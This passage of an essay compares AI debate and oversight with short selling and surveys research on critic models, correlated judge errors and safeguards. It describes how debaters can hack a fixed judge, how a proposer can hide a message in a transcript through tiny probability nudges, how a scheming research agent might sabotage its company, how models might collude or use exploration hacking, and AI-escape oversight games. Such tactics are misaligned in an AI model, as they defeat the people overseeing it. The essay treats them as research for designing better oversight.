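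The study also doesn't compare these companies with others that short sellers targeted just as heavily but that didn't fight back, so it can't show how much an attack on critics adds to the information in short interest. By analogy, a judge might look more closely at an answer if the proposer attacks the critic's motives instead of its objection, but the attack wouldn't prove the answer wrong.

### Banning short selling, or policing it

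A government can stop all short sellers at once by banning short selling. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC banned short selling of financial stocks, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the ban would restore equilibrium to markets. On December 31, Cox told Reuters that the commission would probably not do it again.

*Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Countries introduced and lifted bans on different dates and often for different stocks, which helped separate the effect of the bans from that of the crisis. Under a ban, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. Prices also took longer to reflect news, especially bad news.

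The bans didn't support share prices, except possibly those of US financial companies, and the bank bailouts that the US government announced at about the same time could explain that exception. The bans damaged trading less in shares with listed options, which gave pessimists another way to bet on a fall. *Short Selling Bans and Bank Stability* reports that bans destabilized the financial institutions they were meant to help.

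South Korea banned short selling in November 2023. The Financial Services Commission's *Short Sale Reform Measures Introduced to Prevent Illegal Trading Activities* (2024) attributes the ban to routine naked short selling, the sale of shares without first borrowing them. Share prices became more volatile over the next three months (Lee, 2024, *Korean stock market volatility up since short-selling ban*), although something other than the ban could have caused this. The Asia Business Daily noted in November 2023 that an earlier ban had covered most of the stocks in an April 2023 price-manipulation scandal.

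Korea lifted the ban on March 31, 2025, and introduced rules against the abuse itself. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31* (2025), a central computer system now checks for naked short sales, and deliberate offenders face fines of four to six times their profit. Similarly, if a critic learns a trick, an AI developer can block the trick and keep using the critic, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit.

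Since December 2024, Korea has also required investors to disclose net short positions worth 0.01% of a company's shares or one billion won (about $700,000). Disclosure helps regulators and other investors, but a company may also use it to identify critics to sue. Beber and Pagano found that trading became easier where investors had to disclose short sales. They didn't measure how many investigations short sellers started or abandoned, so it remains unclear whether disclosure discourages criticism.

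### Anonymous critics and named publishers

Lamont describes short sellers as wanting both publicity and secrecy. The price falls sooner if they convince other investors, but they are harder to sue if they stay hidden. Borrowing shares may also become more expensive if other investors copy the trade. A pseudonym makes publicity safer but gives the author less reason to be accurate.

The Luckin report partly avoided this problem because Muddy Waters published it. Readers didn't know who had organized the customer counts, but they knew that Muddy Waters had called the work credible and bet against Luckin's stock. This arrangement works only if the publisher can check the evidence and afford a lawsuit.

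An AI developer can resolve the conflict more easily. It can give each version of a critic a permanent identification number, and a record keeper outside the debate can track how that version's objections turn out. The developer can still hide the critic's identity from the proposer, which makes the critic's weaknesses harder to exploit. The permanent number also prevents a critic from escaping a bad record by changing its name.

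### Forty months at Freedom Holding

A critic may need protection for years before anyone confirms its accusation. In August 2023, the short-selling firm Hindenburg Research accused Freedom Holding, a Nasdaq-listed brokerage based in Kazakhstan, of fabricating revenue and evading sanctions. The SEC (2026) charged the company and its chief executive, Timur Turlov, with fraud on December 4, 2026.

The SEC alleges that Freedom claimed to offer customers newly listed US shares that it had no access to, listed non-existent securities on their account statements, and improperly recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in commissions as revenue. According to the complaint, the value of the US shares that Freedom owes its customers grew from about $400 million in 2020 to almost $4 billion in 2026. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

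Hindenburg's report may not have prompted the case. The SEC had been questioning the company since 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaire Kazakh Brokerage CEO Got SEC Enforcement Warning* (2026). The SEC formally warned Turlov on March 11, 2026, which the company disclosed in a June 1 filing. A few days before the filing, bne IntelliNews' *Timur Turlov’s Freedom Holding Corp* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $9 billion. The charges also overlap only partly with Hindenburg's accusations, since the SEC's announcement doesn't mention sanctions.

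The shares closed 25.4% lower on the day of the charges, according to EconoTimes' *Freedom Holding Shares Sink 25.4% After SEC Alleges Fraud* (2026). Suppose a short seller had paid 10% a year to borrow the shares since Hindenburg's report, and the price had otherwise stayed the same. The fees would have come to about a third of the position's value, so the short seller would have lost money despite the fall.

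A developer that records how often a critic is right should count unsettled objections separately instead of treating them as false. Otherwise it may retrain or replace a critic whose best objections take the longest to confirm. A bad critic could exploit the separate count by making only objections that nobody can settle, so the developer should also track how many of each critic's objections remain open.

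### What could silence a critic model

An ordinary training rule can be enough to silence an AI critic, even though it has no livelihood to lose and nobody wishes it harm. The case for the protections below comes from markets and simple arithmetic about rewards, not from experiments on AI critics.

**Unpopular objections.** Suppose a critic gains a point when the judge upholds its objection and loses one when the judge rejects it. The critic objects 100 times that a proposer has left out a failed test, and it is right 80 times. But the judge considers the omission unimportant and upholds only 28 of the correct objections and two of the false ones. The critic gains 30 points and loses 70, so training will teach it to stop mentioning failed tests.

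The developer could check some of the rejected objections and award bonus points for those that were correct. In this example, 52 of the 70 rejected objections were correct. If the developer audits 10% of rejections, it will find about five correct objections on average, and a bonus of eight points for each is just enough to make objecting worthwhile. A critic that makes false objections gains nothing from the bonus unless the developer's answer key is wrong.

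The SEC alleges that Freedom and Turlov misled Freedom's auditors, its clearing firms and a research firm that covered it. If so, these outsiders were checking Freedom using information it had falsified. A critic that relies on the proposer's summary of its own work is in the same position, because the proposer controls the evidence the critic sees.

The system that runs the proposer's code and searches should therefore save the records itself, and the proposer should not be able to edit or delete them. If a record is missing, the judge should treat the claim that depends on it as unsupported. The records can still contain misleading text, such as fake approvals.

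Full access can also help a bad critic, because anyone who searches thousands of pages of working notes will find something that looks suspicious out of context. The protocol could let the critic read everything but require it to make specific objections and attach the relevant record to each. The proposer could then show the judge the surrounding text.

A developer can get a flawed answer approved by repeating the debate and discarding the verdicts against it. Suppose the critic defeats the answer in 70% of debates. One debate gives the developer a 30% chance of approval, but five independent debates give it an 83% chance of at least one approval. If the developer reports only one approval, readers will think the answer survived a critic, even though the critic may have won the other four debates.

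To prevent this, the developer could tell an outside body in advance which models will debate which question, and how many times. The program that runs the debates would send each verdict directly to that body. If the material is confidential, the program could instead send a cryptographic hash of each verdict, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The body could later confirm that the developer had disclosed every verdict unaltered.

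The developer still needs a way to remove a broken critic. A reasonable rule is to make a developer who withdraws a critic throw out all of its verdicts, including the favorable ones. This lets the developer remove a bad critic whose verdicts are already on record, but stops the developer from calling a critic broken only when the critic objects.

### Critics that make the proposer's mistakes

Even a well-protected critic is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Using models from different companies may not prevent this, because their errors are often similar.

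*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

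It is easy to overstate how alike two models are, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. (Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

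In one study, nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. The study's findings are correlational, so they don't establish that similarity caused the judges' favoritism.

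Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By one standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

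Models had more in common with others of similar strength than with stronger or weaker ones. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. To illustrate what these figures could mean for a critic, suppose a proposer answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 80 wrong. The critic answers the same questions separately and objects whenever its answer differs.

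| Critic | Accuracy | Correlation with proposer's errors | Real errors caught, out of 80 | False objections to 920 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, with independent errors | 92% | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Equally strong, from another leading company | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Weaker open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker model catches more errors than the strong, similar one, but it also makes more than nine times as many false objections. It would be the better critic only if the judge could dismiss false objections with little effort. Making errors unrelated to the proposer's is not enough to make a model a good critic, because a model that guesses at random does that too.

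A real critic reads the proposed answer and looks for faults, which may work better than answering separately. Elasky and colleagues found that even a copy of the proposer was useful in this way in three of their five pairings. But all five used copies, so the experiment can't show whether a critic from another model family would have caught more.

### Choosing an independent critic

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to look for independent models without an answer key. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and used a text-compression program to compare the responses. Two responses that compress much better together than apart share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou then adjusted for what shuffled versions of the responses would predict, which removed the effects of length and character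 frequency.

In all ten groups of benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often, although the association was modest. Five-model panels selected for high diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. The study tested voting rather than criticism, so the measure is better suited to shortlisting critics than to making the final choice.

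To make the final choice, the developer should run each candidate critic against the proposer on questions with known answers, and count the errors it catches and the false objections it makes. This is more informative than counting companies or brands. If resources allow, the developer could also train the critic separately, so that habits the proposer picks up in training don't carry over directly to the critic. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model in both roles, which makes shared habits harder to avoid.

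A critic may also fail to object because agreement is better rewarded. Lamont mentions that companies reward optimistic stock analysts with investment-banking business. A critic would have a similar incentive if it earned reward whenever its assessment of an answer matched the judge's verdict. If 90% of the proposer's answers are right and the judge usually accepts them, the critic can earn a high reward by endorsing every answer.

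Forcing the critic to object would stop this, but it would also produce false objections. A better approach is to let the critic agree or object, and score it on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. If a tenth of the sample is wrong, the developer can give each wrong answer nine times the weight of a right one. A critic that always agrees or always objects will then score 50%.

### Safe harbors for human testers

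People outside AI companies also look for faults in models, and companies can retaliate by suspending their accounts or threatening to sue them for breaching the terms of use. A legal safe harbor is a commitment, in law or company policy, not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow certain rules, which might include protecting users' data and reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing.

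The rules matter because a thief could also claim to be doing research. But the protection should not depend on whether the researcher turns out to be right, since honest researchers are sometimes wrong and can't know that in advance. It also should not depend solely on the company's judgment of who acted in good faith. Solv-Ex accused its critics of spreading false information, and it almost certainly would not have granted them a safe harbor.

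## Where the comparison fails for AI systems

AI debate lacks several things that help investors find out who was right, such as bankruptcies, rival short sellers and the fear of losing money. A developer has to replace them or work without them, and experiments can show how much each one matters. Debate also has a few advantages that stock exchanges can't offer.

### Answers that never arrive

Luckin eventually admitted that it had inflated its sales, and Wirecard ran out of money. Events like these settle only some disputes, but they help investors learn which short sellers to trust.

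Many AI outputs are never tested by later events. If a model summarizes 10,000 pages that nobody else will read, or a company drops a project on a model's advice, nobody may ever find out whether the model was right. The developer then can't score the critic's past objections, hold back part of its reward until the answer is known, or notice that the judge has become unreliable.

Buhl and colleagues would get around the missing answer key by showing, ideally with a proof, that debate gives nearly the same answers as a much slower procedure. The slow procedure writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them. This is impractical for real questions, but a developer could test small ones. With four possible statements at each of three turns, there are only 64 paths, so the developer could check whether a single debate usually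 reaches the same verdict as the full procedure. Even if the verdicts matched, they could both be wrong, so Buhl and colleagues separately assume that the slow procedure finds the truth.

A developer could also use questions whose answers become known only later, such as whether a published experiment will replicate. The developer would train the model through debate, wait for the results and compare them with the judge's verdicts. If the judge approved more answers as training went on but the share of correct answers stayed the same, the judge's approval would have become a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Passing this test would be only partly reassuring, because these questions may be easier to argue about honestly than questions whose answers never become known.

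### A critic that the developer chose

Anyone who can borrow a company's shares can bet against it without the company's permission, so if one short seller misses a fraud, another may notice it. In an AI debate, the developer usually picks one critic, and an error that this critic can't see goes unchallenged every time. The audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend compares the chosen critic with the judge, so it wouldn't show what a different critic would have found.

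Opening a sample of debates to outsiders would give some idea of how many errors go unfound. Suppose the usual critic finds 40 real errors in 500 answers. Outside specialists and models from other companies examine the same answers and find 30, including 20 that the usual critic had already found. If the two searches were independent, the usual critic catches about two thirds of errors (20 out of 30), so there are about 60 in total. The two searches found 50 between them, so both missed about 10. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

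The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because the usual critic and the outsiders both tend to find the easy errors. This increases the overlap between their findings and makes the usual critic look more thorough than it is. But if the outsiders keep finding many errors that the usual critic missed, the developer has good reason to replace that critic, or to keep paying outsiders for every error they can prove.

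### Judges with nothing at stake

An investor who keeps believing false reports loses money and has less left to move prices with, but a debate judge can usually keep voting however often it is wrong. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants received $4.50 for taking part and only 50 cents more for naming the culprit.

Larger stakes might make judges more careful, but Wirecard's investors had their own savings at risk and still believed the company. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that money would cure a bias people don't know they have, and this is easy to test. Researchers could show people the same manipulated debates and offer half of them a $20 bonus and the other half 50 cents. By a rough calculation, they would need more than 4,000 participants to detect whether the higher bonus halved the effect of the rhetoric.

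A language model has no savings, so the nearest equivalent to a short seller's loss is a loss of influence. On a panel of judges, the developer could halve the weight of a judge's vote each time it misjudged a case with a known answer. A judge with five more errors than its colleagues would have a thirty-second of their weight. This would not correct a bias that all the judges share, because they would all lose weight together.

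### Training against the same judge

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post based on a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, compares debate with an efficient market whose customers are wrong about what they want. Suppose people expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they will get. In invented numbers, a lollipop costs 20 cents to make and gives 10 cents' worth of enjoyment, but customers expect 30 cents' worth. Competition pushes the price down to 20 cents. Customers still end up 10 cents worse off on each lollipop they buy, although the market is perfectly efficient.

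Competition similarly forces each debater to make the most persuasive argument it can find. If the judge is biased, that argument may be false, and more skilled debaters will be better at finding it.

The parallel is weaker than it looks because a debater can win by exposing its opponent's trick, while a rival lollipop seller gains little by telling customers they will be disappointed. The argument therefore applies only where the judge still prefers the falsehood after hearing the best reply to it. The post's author thinks such cases are too common to ignore, but gives no estimate and spent only a few minutes on the question.

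The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle how common they are. The researchers added manipulative rhetoric to one side's speeches but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate, and nobody pointed out the rhetoric to the judges. A follow-up could let the opponent read the manipulated speech and rewrite its reply. If that removed most of the 8.6-point effect, debate would work better than the lollipop market.

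The forum argument also assumes that the debaters have learned this particular judge's weaknesses, which they can do in training. A short seller addresses thousands of investors with different views and may publish a few reports a year. A model in training can try thousands of arguments on one judge that never changes, which is why Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking unless the developer restrains the players.

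Even a very rare weakness matters under these conditions. Suppose that one in every 200 wrong answers contains a phrase that fools the judge. A model that submits one wrong answer has a 0.5% chance of fooling the judge. If the model writes ten wrong answers and submits the one the judge rates highest, the chance is about 5%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. Training works differently, but it also searches through many attempts and keeps what the judge rewards.

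Developers can use this kind of selection as a test that takes little compute. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses it in place of training, and finds that choosing the best of ten attempts raises accuracy by 20 to 40% but already produces judge hacking in some cases. A developer could repeat the selection with 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts on questions with known answers. If the judge's approval keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, longer training would probably do harm.

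*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a test of this kind, in which agents reveal small parts of an image to a fixed judge. As the agents became more capable, accuracy fell in consultancy but stayed level in debate, which supports using a critic. However, debate barely did better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent may have prevented manipulation without adding much information.

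### Debaters that outgrow the judge

Professional short sellers know more about accounting than most investors, but the difference doesn't grow every few months. New AI models can be much more capable than the people or older models that judge them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker overseer copes as this gap widens. They measured general ability by Elo, a rating system from chess. Their ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. They also gave each model separate ratings for how well it oversaw others and how well it evaded oversight in four games. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

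1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't always produce a 400-point gap in a particular game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but were no better at beating the judge as debaters. This held on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth neither rating changed much with capability.

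Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every link has to succeed, so two links that each succeed 70% of the time give only a 49% chance of overall success. The table shows their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
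|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate ranks first mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. A success rate of 51.7% is therefore close to useless, although the trend for better judges is encouraging.

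The estimates extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. They also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, and they warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for any current pair of models, but a developer can repeat the measurement. The developer would have each new model debate the same questions before the same judge, and would replace the judge before its accuracy fell to the level it could reach without a debate. To test for collusion, the developer could secretly instruct both sides to defend the same falsehood in some debates.

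### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A share price that is too high today can fall next month. The fall doesn't repay the people who bought in the meantime, but later buyers pay a fairer price. An AI agent that wins approval for a bad action might delete the only copy of some data or publish a secret, and a better verdict the next day would not undo either.

Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm. They calculate the amount at risk by multiplying the most damage one decision could do by the number of decisions the system makes between rounds of training. If a bad decision can waste at most $1,000 and the developer retrains the system every 50 decisions, about $50,000 is at risk. Retraining more often hardly helps if a single decision could cause a catastrophe.

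Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets everything. Another version of the model then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

The argument depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad, a run is extremely unlikely to contain 30 bad actions but has about a 97% chance of containing at least five. A scheming model's errors also wouldn't be independent. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be 1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the data center partly to prevent this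 kind of coordination, although they note that copies of a model might coordinate without communicating.

The debate has to come before any action that nobody can undo, and an unresolved objection should be enough to stop the action. A developer could test this with drills, by instructing a model to get approval for a harmless stand-in, such as deleting a marked dummy file, and counting how often it succeeds. A judge that is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions could still fail most of these drills.

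### A correct verdict with a hidden message

A short seller can publish an accurate report for reasons the reader doesn't know. Similarly, a debater can win honestly and still use its arguments for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the proposer shows this correctly, but it picks the evidence so that readers will also blame poor maintenance. Nobody asked about maintenance, and the critic has no reason to object.

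They prove that this can happen in a version of the 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The debate concerns a long computation that writes one binary digit at a time and may consult human judgment along the way:

1. The proposer claims that the computation will probably end in "yes".
2. At each step, the proposer reports the probability that the next digit is 1.
3. The two sides jointly draw a random number that neither controls, and use it with the reported probability to choose the digit.
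4. The critic can challenge any probability. The judge then samples that step many times and rejects the proposer's claim if the report was too far off.
5. If the critic never objects, the last digit decides the debate.

Suppose the proposer knows some unrelated yes-or-no fact. It works out each probability honestly, then adds a tiny amount *Δ* if the fact is true or subtracts *Δ* if it is false. No single report is wrong enough for a challenge to succeed, but these small shifts change how often 1 appears in the transcript.

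Coin tosses illustrate why this reveals the fact. If the nudge changes the chance of heads from 50% to either 51% or 49%, an observer learns almost nothing from a single toss. But after 40,000 tosses, the observer should see about 20,400 heads in one case and 19,600 in the other, and luck usually moves the total by only about 100.

Holland and colleagues show that the proposer's chance of winning barely changes as long as *Δ* is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 and grows with how sensitive the computation is to small errors. The information in the transcript grows roughly in proportion to *Δ*² times the number of steps, until the transcript reveals the fact. When *d* is 150, the largest safe nudge is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so revealing one fact would take on the order of millions of steps.

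Few people would read a debate that long, so this leak matters mostly for very large automated systems. The bridge example is more worrying in practice, because choosing which true evidence to present can influence a reader within a page. The proof also doesn't show that models will learn to do either, and revealing an extra fact is often harmless. It would be harmful if the fact were confidential, if the transcript carried a message to another AI system, or if the proposer were slowly changing the judge's opinions.

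As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the proposer's average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors largely cancel out in this average, so a steady nudge becomes visible. A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch a nudge of 1/(16*d*). With this rule, an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer whose nudge is large enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the steady nudge. A proposer could still avoid detection by alternating its nudges up and down in a pattern that only an accomplice knows, and the rule requires the judge to do more checking.

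A developer could look for hidden messages by preparing pairs of cases that have the same correct verdict but differ in some other fact, then checking whether another model can guess that fact from the transcript. The developer could also ask human readers about something the debate didn't cover, as Carro and colleagues did to see whether what people learned carried over to a related question. Accuracy on that question was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same design could show whether a debater who wins honestly has also led readers to believe something false.

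### What developers can do that investors can't

An AI developer can test a critic by planting errors in a set of correct answers and counting how many it finds, but nobody can plant frauds in the stock market to test short sellers. If the critic finds 150 of 200 planted errors, its detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the ones models make, or the critic may learn to spot only the planted kind.

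The developer can also rerun a debate with one thing changed, such as the critic's objection or the order of the speakers, whereas the SEC could run its short-selling pilot only once.

A good critic is very easy to copy, so thousands of copies can each examine a different answer. Copies add little when they examine the same answer, because their errors are correlated. In *SLMJury* (2026), even the best three-judge panel, drawn from the five most accurate judges, was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone.

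An AI critic also pays no borrowing fees and can't lose a lawsuit, so a developer can keep an unresolved objection on file for years at almost no cost. The developer still has to pay for computing, and Kenton and colleagues found that training with a critic took more steps to reach peak accuracy than training without one.

### Does debate need a market's institutions?

A defender of debate could reply that most of these differences don't matter. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training needs only a judge whose verdicts reward true answers more than false ones, not thousands of investors, public reports or courts. The critic doesn't even have to be honest, as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* treats the proposer's accuracy as the final measure of success.

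The judge can make mistakes, as the reply says, but their effect on training depends on how they are distributed. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time at random, a true answer still wins 90% of the time on every kind of question, so training favors the truth everywhere. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of question, and the judge is always right on nine and always wrong on the tenth. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish this judge from the first, since both are right 90% of the time, but training with this one will teach the model to give false answers to every question of the tenth kind.

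Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to accuracy scores for a related reason. A judge that believes whatever a model says will be right most of the time if the model is usually truthful, but it gives the model no reason to stay truthful. They instead measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

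score difference = log(*p* for the true answer) − log(*p* for the false answer)

Each *p* is the probability the judge gives to an answer after a model has argued for it. If the judge gives 0.8 to a truthful model's answer and 0.6 to a lying model's, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. A short seller could similarly compare the profit from a true report with the profit from a false one.

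The test used 100 school mathematics problems and a version of the score for which 2 is perfect. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and a single argument with no reply scored 1.23. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so letting the judge question a possibly dishonest consultant was much worse than leaving the judge alone. Debate's advantage over the judge alone is modest, and corresponds to giving the right answer an average probability of about 86% instead of 81%.

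Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instructed their models to argue for false answers, so the test doesn't show how a model would lie after learning to do so in training. The test also needs questions with known answers, and its result is an average, which could hide one kind of question on which lying is the better strategy. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases in future. That would immediately reveal the problem in the example of the two judges.

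A good training signal is also only part of what Buhl and colleagues say a developer has to show. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the models to debate about as well as they can.
2. Models that debate this well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The models keep doing so once people are using them.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

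The judge's accuracy matters most for the second claim. That claim also requires that obfuscated arguments don't win and that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the conclusion. The first claim can fail even with a perfect judge, because a model might use exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strong counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it. As a possible check, Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. The third claim requires training to continue during use, and the fourth depends on the setting. Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind.

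The reply therefore works for only some market institutions. Debate does not need stock loans or margin calls. But investors discover that a price was wrong through answers that arrive later and through outside critics, and a developer without these may not notice when the training signal stops being accurate. The reply holds almost as it stands for a developer training a model to solve mathematics problems, because an answer key will reveal the problem. There is no such key for an agent trained to run experiments and change computer systems on its own, so its developer may discover a bad verdict only after the agent has acted on it.
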